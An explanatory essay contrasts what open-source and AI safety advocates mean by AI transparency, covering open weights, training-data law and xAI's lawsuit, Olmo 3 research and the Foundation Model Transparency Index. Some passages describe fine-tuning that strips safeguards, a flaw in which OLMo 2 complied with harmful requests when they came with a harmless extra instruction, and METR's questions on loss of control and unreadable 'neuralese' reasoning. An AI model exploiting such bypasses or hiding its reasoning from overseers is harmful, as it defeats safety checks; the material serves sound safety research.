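# What transparency means to open-source advocates and to AI safety advocates

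## What open-source advocates and AI safety advocates each mean by transparency

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), transparency means that the companies that build AI models let outsiders learn something about the models or how the companies handle them. Few people oppose it, but the two groups that have pressed for it hardest, open-source advocates and AI safety advocates, want different things.

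Open-source advocates want AI developers to release the model itself. This extends a practice from software, where programmers have published code since the 1980s so that anyone can study, change and share it. AI safety advocates worry that a very capable model could help someone make a biological weapon, or could escape human control, so they ask developers to account for their own conduct: what their tests found, which precautions they take and what has gone wrong. A company can meet nearly all of one group's requests while meeting almost none of the other's.

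### The basic terms

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples, and the final weights largely determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer. They can also change how it behaves by training it further on their own examples, a process called fine-tuning.

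An open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the company keeps the weights, and customers send questions to a server and get answers back. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, reserves the label "open-source AI" for systems released with their weights, their code and detailed information about their training data, so that people can use, study, modify and share them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) records continuing disagreement over which components a developer must release for a model to count as open source.

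A system card, or model card, is a document a developer publishes alongside a model, describing the model's capabilities, limits and test results.

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Engineers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication, and lawmakers use the total to define which models a law covers. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who downloads the weights can count them, but outsiders usually know the number of tokens only if the developer discloses it. The weights alone are therefore not enough to calculate a figure on which a legal duty may depend.

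### The two demands side by side

| | The model (openness) | The developer's conduct (safety disclosure) |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer discloses | Weights, and in the fuller version code and training data | Safety policies, test results, reports of incidents |
| To whom | Everyone, on the same terms | The public for some of it, regulators or chosen experts for the rest |
| Whether an outsider can check it | Yes, for how the model behaves | Seldom, without access to the model or the company |
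| Whether the developer can withdraw it | No | It can revise a document, or publish none for the next model |

Anyone can download openly released weights, including criminals, so the question of audience rarely arises. Safety advocates have to decide who should receive which information. For example, biosecurity officials need to know at once if a model can explain a new route to a pathogen, but most other people should not have the detailed finding. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) accordingly proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favours more public disclosure, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice a technology's harms, but it also accepts that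 some information should go only to a government agency or a certified auditor.

Openness has the clear advantage for checking models, because a researcher who holds the weights can devise a test, run it, and run it again after fine-tuning the safeguards away. Open-source advocates are among those who point out the limits of this advantage. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, objects in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that someone with only the weights still cannot see how the developer built the model, what it trained the model on, or why the model behaves as it does. He calls such a release "open distribution". Paris and Rismani add in *When Openness Fails* (2025) that a licence letting everyone modify a model may be of little use to most people, because they cannot afford the computing power to do so.

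Safety disclosure is much harder to check. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, describes preparing a report on the risk that AI companies lose control of their own systems. METR sent the companies a questionnaire. Every question needed an obvious connection to that risk, so METR could not make open requests, such as asking for a full description of the training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they liked. METR asked whether any model reasons in "neuralese", an internal code that, unlike English, people cannot read. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all answered that they did not use such designs. A friend of the staff member compared the exercise to auditing a building's security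 without blueprints, by asking the owner about unlocked doors.

The consequences of the two demands differ most when a developer wants to withdraw what it has released. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, stresses that nobody can recall a model after release and that users can get round its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. The 25 companies and organisations behind NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against early restrictions on such models, concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. A developer cannot take back the information in a system card either, but the card does not let anyone use the model, and the developer can still repair the model or switch it off. The weakness of safety disclosure is that it goes out of date with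 every new model and the developer can stop updating it.

### An invented example

Suppose a company, Alder, trains a model named Heron. Before release, Alder's staff ask an early version 200 questions about growing and altering dangerous viruses, and it gives useful answers to 60 of them. The staff train Heron to refuse, repeat the test, and count four useful answers. Two biologists on the team want another month of work, but management releases Heron on schedule.

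If Alder publishes only the weights, anyone can download Heron and question it. A skilled laboratory can fine-tune it until the refusals disappear, and may find that the knowledge behind those 60 answers is still there. The weights won't show that Alder ran a test, how the early version scored, or that the biologists objected. A full open-source release, with code and data, would let outsiders see whether Heron was trained on virology papers, but not what Alder knew when it decided to go ahead.

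Now suppose Alder keeps the weights private and publishes a system card with both scores. The public learns that the danger existed and that the company did something about it. But nobody outside Alder can rerun the test, because the early version is on Alder's servers and the version customers use may be behind a filter that blocks such questions before Heron receives them. If the questions were too easy, or Alder graded the answers generously, a reader of the card has little chance of finding out. The biologists' objection may well be missing from the card too, which is one reason safety advocates ask for legal protection for employees who raise concerns.

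These two kinds of disclosure are easy to confuse because the same word covers both. Bengio and his co-authors define "institutional transparency" broadly enough to include sharing training data and model architectures as well as safety measures and decision-making processes. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report California Governor Gavin Newsom requested, separate openness from transparency: "Openness and transparency are not the same, and often are conflated with each other". They add that the two are related, because public weights allow the deeper inspection that some safety and security research needs, and because developers of open-weight models have so far tended to disclose more about other things too. The second link is a habit of certain companies, and Bommasani and colleagues say explicitly that releasing weights does not guarantee it, so Alder could publish Heron and never mention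 the 200 questions.

### What safety advocates asked for before the laws

Safety advocates had drawn up most of their list before American law required developers to publish their safety policies and test results. An early version, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, appeared in TIME in October 2024, just after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI and by then ran the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They still disagreed about the bill, but together they proposed measures that a government could impose or companies could adopt voluntarily.

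The first was that a company should tell the public when it first observes a major new capability in a model, as measured by its own safety plan. It would not have to explain how it achieved the capability, and the government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Companies should also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, as Anthropic had done with its "constitution" for Claude and OpenAI with its Model Spec. They should publish their safety cases, which are reasoned explanations of why a model will not cause a catastrophe. They could redact these where necessary, and no regulator would have to approve them. The law should also protect employees who report violations or extreme risks.

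Nothing on this list requires a company to release weights, code or training data. Ball and Kokotajlo do borrow the open-source argument that published code tends to be more secure because more people look for its faults, and they expect the same of published training goals. But they want many people to examine the documents, whereas open-source advocates want many people to examine the model.

Some months later, the companies were falling short even of what they had promised. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about its safety tests, and that OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. (Transformer's main backer is Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work.) Until Google published that information, outsiders could not tell whether it had run any safety tests. According to the article,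 experts wanted concrete test results, prompt notice of breakthroughs, forecasts of coming risks with detailed descriptions of the countermeasures, and whistleblower protection or independent audits.

AI safety advocates call for audits because they think documents are not enough. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who had read OpenAI's published biological-risk tests for its o1-preview model and could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk. He doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

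Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues for making disclosure a legal duty, because people disagree about whether and when models could cause a catastrophe, and disclosure would give policymakers evidence for deciding whether to regulate further. Each covered developer would publish a framework for managing such risks and a system card with every new model. Anthropic also wanted each company to name an officer responsible for carrying out the framework. California's SB 53 of 2025 made a version of this compulsory.

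### Lambert's argument about priorities

Why do two groups that both praise transparency ask for such different things? Nathan Lambert, who was then building fully open models at the Allen Institute for AI, offers an explanation in Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*. OpenAI had just updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to, with only vague release notes. Lambert read this as a sign of what the company now put first, namely the product. He thinks the same reading works for everybody. Each person and company has a ranked list of concerns, a "priority stack", and since effort is limited, what they ask to have opened reveals the ranking. He names several things people might want to see:

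- Capability transparency means news of what the latest models can do, including unreleased ones. It matters most to people who fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems.
- Base model transparency means access to the model as it stands after the first and largest stage of training. Researchers who study that stage want it, though Lambert expects its importance to shrink.
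- Pre-moderation transparency means access to a model without its content filter or some of its training to refuse. It shows what an open-weight model of similar ability might do a few months later.
- Reward model transparency concerns the model that scores answers during training. Researchers can use it to test whose preferences the developer has built in.
- Training specification transparency covers documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which help customers to plan and regulators to see what a company is aiming at.

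Some items on the list could belong to either camp. Base models and reward models are parts of the system, which open-source advocates tend to ask for, but the people who want a reward model may well be alignment researchers. Similarly, an outside biologist would need the pre-moderation version of Heron to check Alder's figure of 60.

Lambert counts himself among those who worry about concentration of power, and he fears that powerful AI will make a few companies still more dominant. He expects this to take years and thinks a sudden takeoff in AI capability is unlikely, so to him it makes sense to open the whole training process and let thousands of academics learn from it. He places Kokotajlo among those who seriously fear an intelligence explosion in the short term and whose first priority is early warning. He also distances himself from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a vocal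 supporter of open source that later signed the NVIDIA letter. In his view, the firm has a financial stake in models being useful and less of one in their being easy to study.

This persuasively explains why reasonable people ask for different disclosures, but it is a less reliable way to infer what someone fears from what they ask for. Kokotajlo still fits his place in it. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he thinks that under present race conditions humans will more likely than not lose control of AI. But he and Ball had already warned in 2024 that secret, highly capable systems would create a dangerous imbalance of power. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* of 2026 gives the abuse of power by companies and governments as its second most important reason for what it calls "total research transparency". Under that proposal,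 nearly all code, algorithms and experiments at the leading AI projects would be public, and anyone could pay for computing time to run experiments on the newest models. The weights and much of the training data would stay locked in the data centres.

This is close to the reverse of an open-weight release, which publishes the weights but not the method. It also gives Landay much of what he misses in such releases. The plan departs from open-source advocacy by keeping the weights secret, on the expectation that leaked weights would speed up covert projects and make misuse easier. It accepts real drawbacks in disclosing the rest. By its own very rough estimate, about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects, and companies might avoid safety research whose results would embarrass them. The METR evaluator would welcome the scheme but thinks a more limited system of outside audits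 will probably happen instead.

Many people hold both demands. Lambert supports much of what Kokotajlo's group asks for, and wants more public release as well as more private access for approved testers. The signatories of the NVIDIA letter argue that open weights can improve safety because more people can look for a model's flaws. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says open-weight models spread power more widely and make safety research possible. It also warns that some models could enable acute misuse if their weights were public, while others could hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power if their weights were kept private. On that view, no single answer fits all models, and someone has to know what a particular model can do before deciding whether to release it.

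## Training data: the Open Source AI Definition and California's AB 2013

Open-source advocates agree that a full release includes more than the weights, but disagree about how much of the training data it must include. The Open Source Initiative set out its position in October 2024, in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. A month earlier, California had enacted AB 2013, which requires companies that offer generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) to publish a summary of the data they trained it on. This is a small part of what open-source advocates ask for. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging the law in court.

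### What the definition requires

The Open Source Initiative takes its four freedoms, to use (for any purpose), study, modify and share, from the free software movement. To exercise them, people need the system in the form in which its own makers would change it. For ordinary software that form is the source code, since hardly anyone can usefully edit a compiled program. For a model, the definition names three components:

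- Parameters, meaning the weights and other configuration settings. The definition mentions checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, only as something a developer might include.
- Code, meaning all the source code for training and running the system, including the programs that processed and filtered the data.
- Data information, meaning enough detail about the training data "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

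To meet the data requirement, a developer must describe all the data it trained on, including data it cannot share. The description must cover where the data came from and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or available from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get it.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that developers must share any training data that others may legally copy and redistribute. A description or a pointer is enough only for data that people can inspect online but perhaps not republish, data that is for sale, and private data such as medical records. The text of the definition itself requires only descriptions and lists, and BigDATAwire (2024) reported that developers do not have to hand over data that they could legally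 share.

People can also disagree about how close "substantially equivalent" has to be, and the Initiative does not review individual systems. During drafting, volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed, because components were missing or the licence was too restrictive. The Initiative says these results are not certifications.

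### Whether a description is enough

The best argument for accepting a description of the training data is that some developers can't legally share the data itself. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on its patients' records but not to publish them. In many places, copyright law lets a developer train on a text but not redistribute it, and what counts as public domain differs from country to country. The Open Source Initiative argues that requiring developers to release all their data would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. With a good description and the code, a second hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients' records and train its own version.

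The Initiative adds that training data is not equivalent to source code. People who want to change a model do not necessarily go back to the original data. The volunteers who helped draft the definition judged the training and data-processing code more important than the data for modifying a system. Some advocates of open research accept the compromise. In Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*, Stella Biderman, who directs the EleutherAI Institute, the non-profit that developed Pythia, calls the definition a necessary step that meets the needs of independent researchers.

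Opponents reply that without the data nobody can fully reproduce a system or check it for security problems. *More than open*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), similarly calls open access to pre-training data "a must have" for understanding how a model behaves. An argument that seems even stronger is that developers can describe only what they know about their data, and they know rather little about what trillions of words of text contain. Their description will leave out anything they overlooked.

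Much of this disagreement arises because the four freedoms require different things. The code and a description of the data may well be enough to modify a model. Having the data itself is plainly better for studying one, which is mostly what safety research involves, and the Initiative itself says that openly shared data gives users the best way to study a system. This doesn't solve the hospital's problem, but the legal argument is weaker for the many datasets that contain no patient records. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) welcomed the definition mainly for clarifying what is not open-source AI, but included data sharing among the questions the definition had left contentious.

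Neither side in this dispute asks for what safety advocates want. A developer can satisfy the definition without assessing risks, publishing safety test results or reporting incidents. The closest requirement is the one for code, which covers code used for validation and testing. Alder, the invented company with the virology test, might therefore have to publish the program that ran its 200 questions, but not the scores of 60 and four. The Initiative says it left safety out on purpose. It regards responsible development, including government regulation, as a separate conversation, and points readers to the OECD's principles for AI. The definition's freedom to use a system for any purpose also rules out a licence that forbids dangerous uses.

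### Olmo 3 as a full release

Ai2 publishes its training data as well as describing it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The release includes what the paper calls the entire "model flow", meaning every stage of development. Nathan Lambert, whose account of priorities appears above, was a core contributor.

| Stage of training | What happens | Data that Ai2 published |
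|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict text | A mix of about 6 trillion tokens, and the pool of 9 trillion it came from |
| Midtraining | More of the same, with selected mathematics, code and question-answering | 100 billion tokens, from a pool of 2 trillion |
| Long-context extension | The model learns to handle long documents | 50 or 100 billion tokens, from a pool of 640 billion |
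| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates example answers | The examples |
| Preference tuning | The model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better | The pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | The model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones | The problems |

Ai2 also released the weights from the end of each stage and many checkpoints in between, the training logs, and the code for training, data processing and testing. The preference tuning uses direct preference optimization (DPO).

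Because the number of tokens is public, anyone can apply the rule of thumb for training compute. The larger model's initial pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens, so it took about 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The whole process up to the first 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips, and Ettinger and colleagues estimate that it cost $2.75 million. That figure excludes the research behind the recipe, but it suggests roughly what a "skilled person" would have to spend to build a substantially equivalent system. Most people can't afford that, but they can still search the published data for a particular document.

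On most of the tests that Ettinger and colleagues report, the later Olmo 3.1 Think comes close to Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size whose training data is not public. Both are much smaller than the leading commercial models. Lambert concedes in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that "these aren't huge models".

### Finding test questions in the training data

Developers compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions. A model trained on those questions will score well without being any more capable, so developers search their training data for copies, usually by matching strings of words, and delete them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that this method misses because they pose the same problem in different words.

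The researchers took all of Olmo 3's main fine-tuning datasets and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. A program converted each passage and each test question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picked out the closest pairs. A language model judged whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test question. The researchers checked the model's judgments against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It missed some duplicates but rarely labelled a pair as duplicates when it wasn't.

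Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate in the data, as did 76% of the problems taken from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. When the researchers ran Ai2's published filter over these duplicates, it removed 5.8% of those for CodeForces and 0.1% of those for MBPP. They also found that one of Ai2's reinforcement learning datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Ai2 reports its models' scores. Ai2 has since corrected the mistake.

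To see whether duplicates matter, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in the reasoning benchmark MuSR. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on those questions and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen. It did not improve on a related benchmark of detective stories, so the model had got better at MuSR but apparently not at reasoning in general. Scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points when reworded questions made up only four in every 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers estimated for real training data.

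The detective stories are a poor check because Olmo 3 was already barely better than guessing on them. The researchers also found no duplicates of MuSR in Ai2's data, so their experiment shows what this kind of contamination can do but doesn't establish that it affected Olmo 3's own MuSR score. They did find copies of ZebraLogic in the data. Ai2 had evidently not noticed them, so even an honest written description of the dataset would not have mentioned them. Safety evaluations also use fixed questions. Spiesberger and colleagues did not examine any, but if questions from a test of harmful requests had leaked into the training data, a model might refuse those requests and still comply with other harmful ones.

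### Tracing a harmful behaviour to its cause

For *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) needed checkpoints and training code as well as data. They wanted to find out which training examples had caused a change in the behaviour of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. To prove it, they would have to alter the data and retrain the model, and they write that the OLMo models are the only recent, competitive ones that come with everything this requires.

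They compared a checkpoint from just before preference tuning with one from just after. Where the two answered a prompt differently, they fed both answers to the earlier checkpoint and recorded the average internal activity for each. The difference between the two averages is a vector, *b*, that points in the direction in which the behaviour changed. Each example in preference tuning is itself a pair of answers, so subtracting the activity for the rejected answer from that for the accepted one gives a vector *d* for the example. The example's score is the cosine of the angle between them:

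score = (*b* · *d*) / (|*b*| |*d*|)

A score near 1 means the example pushed the model in the same direction as the change, and a score near 0 means the two were largely unrelated.

Xiao and Aranguri computed these scores for a random sample of real users' prompts and grouped similar ones together, without deciding beforehand what to look for. Some groups showed harmless changes, such as titles now appearing in bold. Another revealed a safety flaw. After preference tuning, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request when it came with a harmless extra instruction, although it refused the same request on its own. On 120 such prompts, it gave harmful answers about 7% of the time, compared with almost never before preference tuning.

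Mislabelled pairs probably caused the harmful answers. Ai2 had collected answers from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them. In some of the 378,341 resulting pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. When Xiao and Aranguri deleted the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs and repeated the preference tuning, harmful answers fell to 2.9%. When they instead swapped the labels on those pairs, harmful answers fell to 1.7%, which is 78% below the original rate. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing time.

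Someone with only the final weights could have found this flaw by chance and fine-tuned the model to suppress it, but not learned where it came from. Standard safety tests tend to miss it because they present harmful requests without the extra instruction.

Checkpoints are useful even without retraining. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often twelve versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers. On the AILuminate benchmark, the version tuned for ordinary conversation gave unsafe answers 4.8% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% when finished. On another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, the rate rose from 3.0% to 3.9%. In both cases, preference tuning had made the model less safe, and reinforcement learning did not fully reverse the change. Outsiders with only the finished model would not have learned that Ai2 once had a safer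 one. Similarly, biologists could test the early version of Heron themselves if Alder released its checkpoints.

A developer could do all of this research without publishing its training data, either privately or by letting chosen researchers in. But METR's experience with its questionnaire shows how much a company can then restrict what outsiders ask, whereas nobody needed Ai2's permission to look for ZebraLogic in its data. The bigger limitation is that the models researchers can study this way are small and fully open, while the systems that worry safety advocates most are much larger and closed. A fault in how Ai2 labelled its data is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic label theirs. The methods may work on those systems too, but someone inside the companies would have to apply them.

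### What AB 2013 requires

California's law requires far less than the Open Source Initiative does. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians, whether or not they release any weights. According to the court's summary in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), each developer must post on its website a "high-level summary" of its training datasets that covers twelve topics. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports that these include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, whether collection is continuing, and whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information. The developer must also say whether it cleaned or modified the data. It does not have to release the datasets or any source code. The EU similarly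 requires a public summary of training content.

A high-level summary can give very little detail. xAI's takes up two pages, 10 and 11, of its policy document on catastrophic risks. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide to the case from a policy group that supports the law, says that Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies working to comply. The statute leaves them a lot of freedom in how much they say, however. Suppose Alder wrote that it had trained Heron on public web pages, licensed scientific articles and computer-generated text, that it had been collecting since 2021, that some of the material was under copyright or contained personal information, and that it had removed duplicates. This would touch on most of the topics just listed, but a biologist could not tell from it whether the scientific articles included virology, and nobody could use it to build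 an equivalent model or look for leaked test questions.

Summaries that name particular datasets are more useful than those that mention only "publicly available data", because a parent or regulator can look up what others have discovered about a named dataset. For example, researchers have found images of child sexual abuse in several well-known datasets.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that its datasets, and the way it uses them, are valuable "precisely because they are not public". AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists three constitutional claims. By forcing xAI to publish its secrets, the company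 says, California takes its property in breach of the Fifth Amendment. The law also compels it to speak, against the First Amendment, and is too vague to satisfy the Fourteenth.

In general, xAI has a point about trade secrets. A developer can spend years working out which sources to use, in what proportions to mix them and how to filter them, and a competitor could copy those choices at once. Ai2 publishes these details because it is a non-profit that wants others to use them. But AB 2013 does not require that level of detail. If two pages are enough to comply, it is hard to see what secret xAI has lost. If California required more, both xAI's argument and the public's reason for wanting the law would be stronger. SB 53 addresses the same problem by letting developers redact trade secrets from their safety documents.

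The speech claim depends on how courts classify the summaries. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state may require businesses to publish purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, if the requirement serves a legitimate interest and is not unduly burdensome. Supporters of AB 2013 say that a data summary meets this test, much like an ingredient list on food. xAI denies that the summary is commercial speech. It says that California can point to no interest beyond consumer curiosity, and it objects that the law is partly meant to expose "biased" models, which in its view intrudes on a developer's editorial judgement.

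On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. Loring (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, cautions that the judge did not rule that the law is constitutional, only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*).

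Safety organisations have sided with California. On 22 July 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which campaigns for safer technology, filed a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), a submission from outsiders to the case, with 28 other organisations and scholars. They include Encode, the Secure AI Project, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, which all work on AI safety or policy. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his warnings about losing control of AI, and a legal strategist from the Future of Life Institute signed as individuals.

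Their brief singles out consumer protection, public health, child safety and privacy, and has little to do with biological weapons or loss of control. Its examples include chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts and models that repeat someone's private phone number. This may be partly because voice actors and children's charities also signed it. But according to the brief, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning will "shape the constitutional landscape for AI governance", which gives safety groups another reason to care. A ruling that California cannot make xAI describe its data in two pages would help any company that objected to describing its safety tests.

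The Knight First Amendment Institute litigates for free speech, but in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) it asks the court to reject xAI's speech claim, arguing that the public needs to know more about how AI systems work. It does not ask the court to reject the trade-secret claim. In July, CAIDP expected the Ninth Circuit to rule before the end of 2026. Unless the court decides otherwise, xAI and every other developer that AB 2013 covers must keep a summary online.

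## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: both demands scored on one scale

xAI, which is fighting California's training-data law, also shares last place in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In this index, researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score AI companies out of 100 for how much they tell the public about their foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that can power many different products. Some of the questions concern data, compute and code, and others concern risks, safeguards and incidents. The scores can therefore help to test a common assumption, that developers who release their weights are also more forthcoming about safety.

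The 2025 scores give this assumption little support. Open-weight developers disclose far more than closed ones about how they build their models. On average, the two groups disclose the same amount about safety, but the best-known open-weight developers disclose very little about it.

### How a company earns a point

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of the index. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer and xAI. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part. The researchers judged each company on one flagship model from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 or Meta's Llama 4. The index covers only companies, so it excludes Ai2, a non-profit.

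Seven of the companies wrote their own reports, answering every question. For the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the researchers searched the companies' websites, model cards and papers. They also ran an AI agent to find anything they had missed, and checked its findings themselves. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before.

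The index has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question worth one point. The 34 "upstream" indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data and compute. Another 30 concern the model itself and its release, and the 36 "downstream" indicators concern what happens once people use it. Each indicator comes with notes on what counts as a sufficient answer and an example of one. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.

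Companies then had a week to respond to their scores, which often led to further meetings and emails. Their clarifications and corrections raised the average score by almost 10 points. A company can earn some points by saying that it lacks the information and naming who has it. For example, a company that trains its model on rented computers may not know how much energy they used, but it gets the point if it says so and names the cloud provider.

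### Which indicators serve which demand

The three groups do not match the two demands exactly. Most of what open-source advocates ask for is upstream, but the safety indicators are spread over the other two groups. A sample, with the questions slightly reworded, looks like this:

| Serves openness | Serves safety disclosure |
|---|---|
| How much data did the developer use to build the model? | Which risks did the developer consider? |
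| Does anyone outside the company have direct access to the data? | Did it test for risks before release and publish the results with the model? |
| How much compute did the final training run use? | How well do the safeguards trained into the model work? |
| Did it release code for training and running the model? | Which outside parties did it hire to evaluate risks? |
| Did it release the weights? | Does it disclose security incidents and cases of misuse? |

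Many indicators match neither group's demands, such as those on water use, the number of monthly users and the company's largest government contracts. A few match both. One requires a developer to publish the code and prompts for its risk tests so that outsiders can rerun them, which would address the complaint that companies assess the risks of their own models. Only IBM earned that point, and no company earned the equivalent point for tests of its safeguards.

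Releasing the weights earns a developer one point. It also largely reveals the model's size and architecture, which are worth perhaps two more. Open-source advocates could fairly complain that this undervalues weights, since a researcher who has them can discover things that no document mentions. But this scoring makes the index more useful here, because a developer can't get a high score just by releasing its weights.

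### The 2025 scores

The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

The companies also disclosed less about risks than about capabilities. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Companies earned 32% of the available points across the five risk indicators. Eight listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed how well these worked. Wan and colleagues think companies disclose less about risks because good capability results help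 sell a model, whereas published risks could help someone sue the company.

Most of the fall from 58, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) made its headline, came from a change in which companies were included. The average for the nine companies scored in both years went from about 55 to 49, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The indicators also changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed exactly the same, and 55 were new. The researchers deliberately made several of the others stricter than in 2024, when, for instance, a company could win a point for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation".

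However, some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI said it had used Microsoft's computers. In 2025, neither disclosed the equivalent information for its new model. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and its score fell by 29 points.

### Whether open-weight developers disclose more

Five of the 13 companies had released the weights of their flagship models: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta. The table compares them with the eight closed developers, using the scores Wan and colleagues published for each company. "Data and compute" covers 26 indicators on where the data came from, what it consists of, and the computing used. "Safety" covers 17 indicators on risks, safeguards and monitoring after release, including incident reporting. The safety group omits a few related indicators from other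 parts of the index, such as whistleblower protection.

| Share of available points | Five open-weight developers | Eight closed developers |
|---|---|---|
| All indicators, average | 50% | 35% |
| All indicators, median | 32% | 37% |
| Data and compute, average | 44% | 15% |
| Data and compute, median | 27% | 8% |
| Safety, average | 38% | 38% |
| Safety, median | 18% | 44% |

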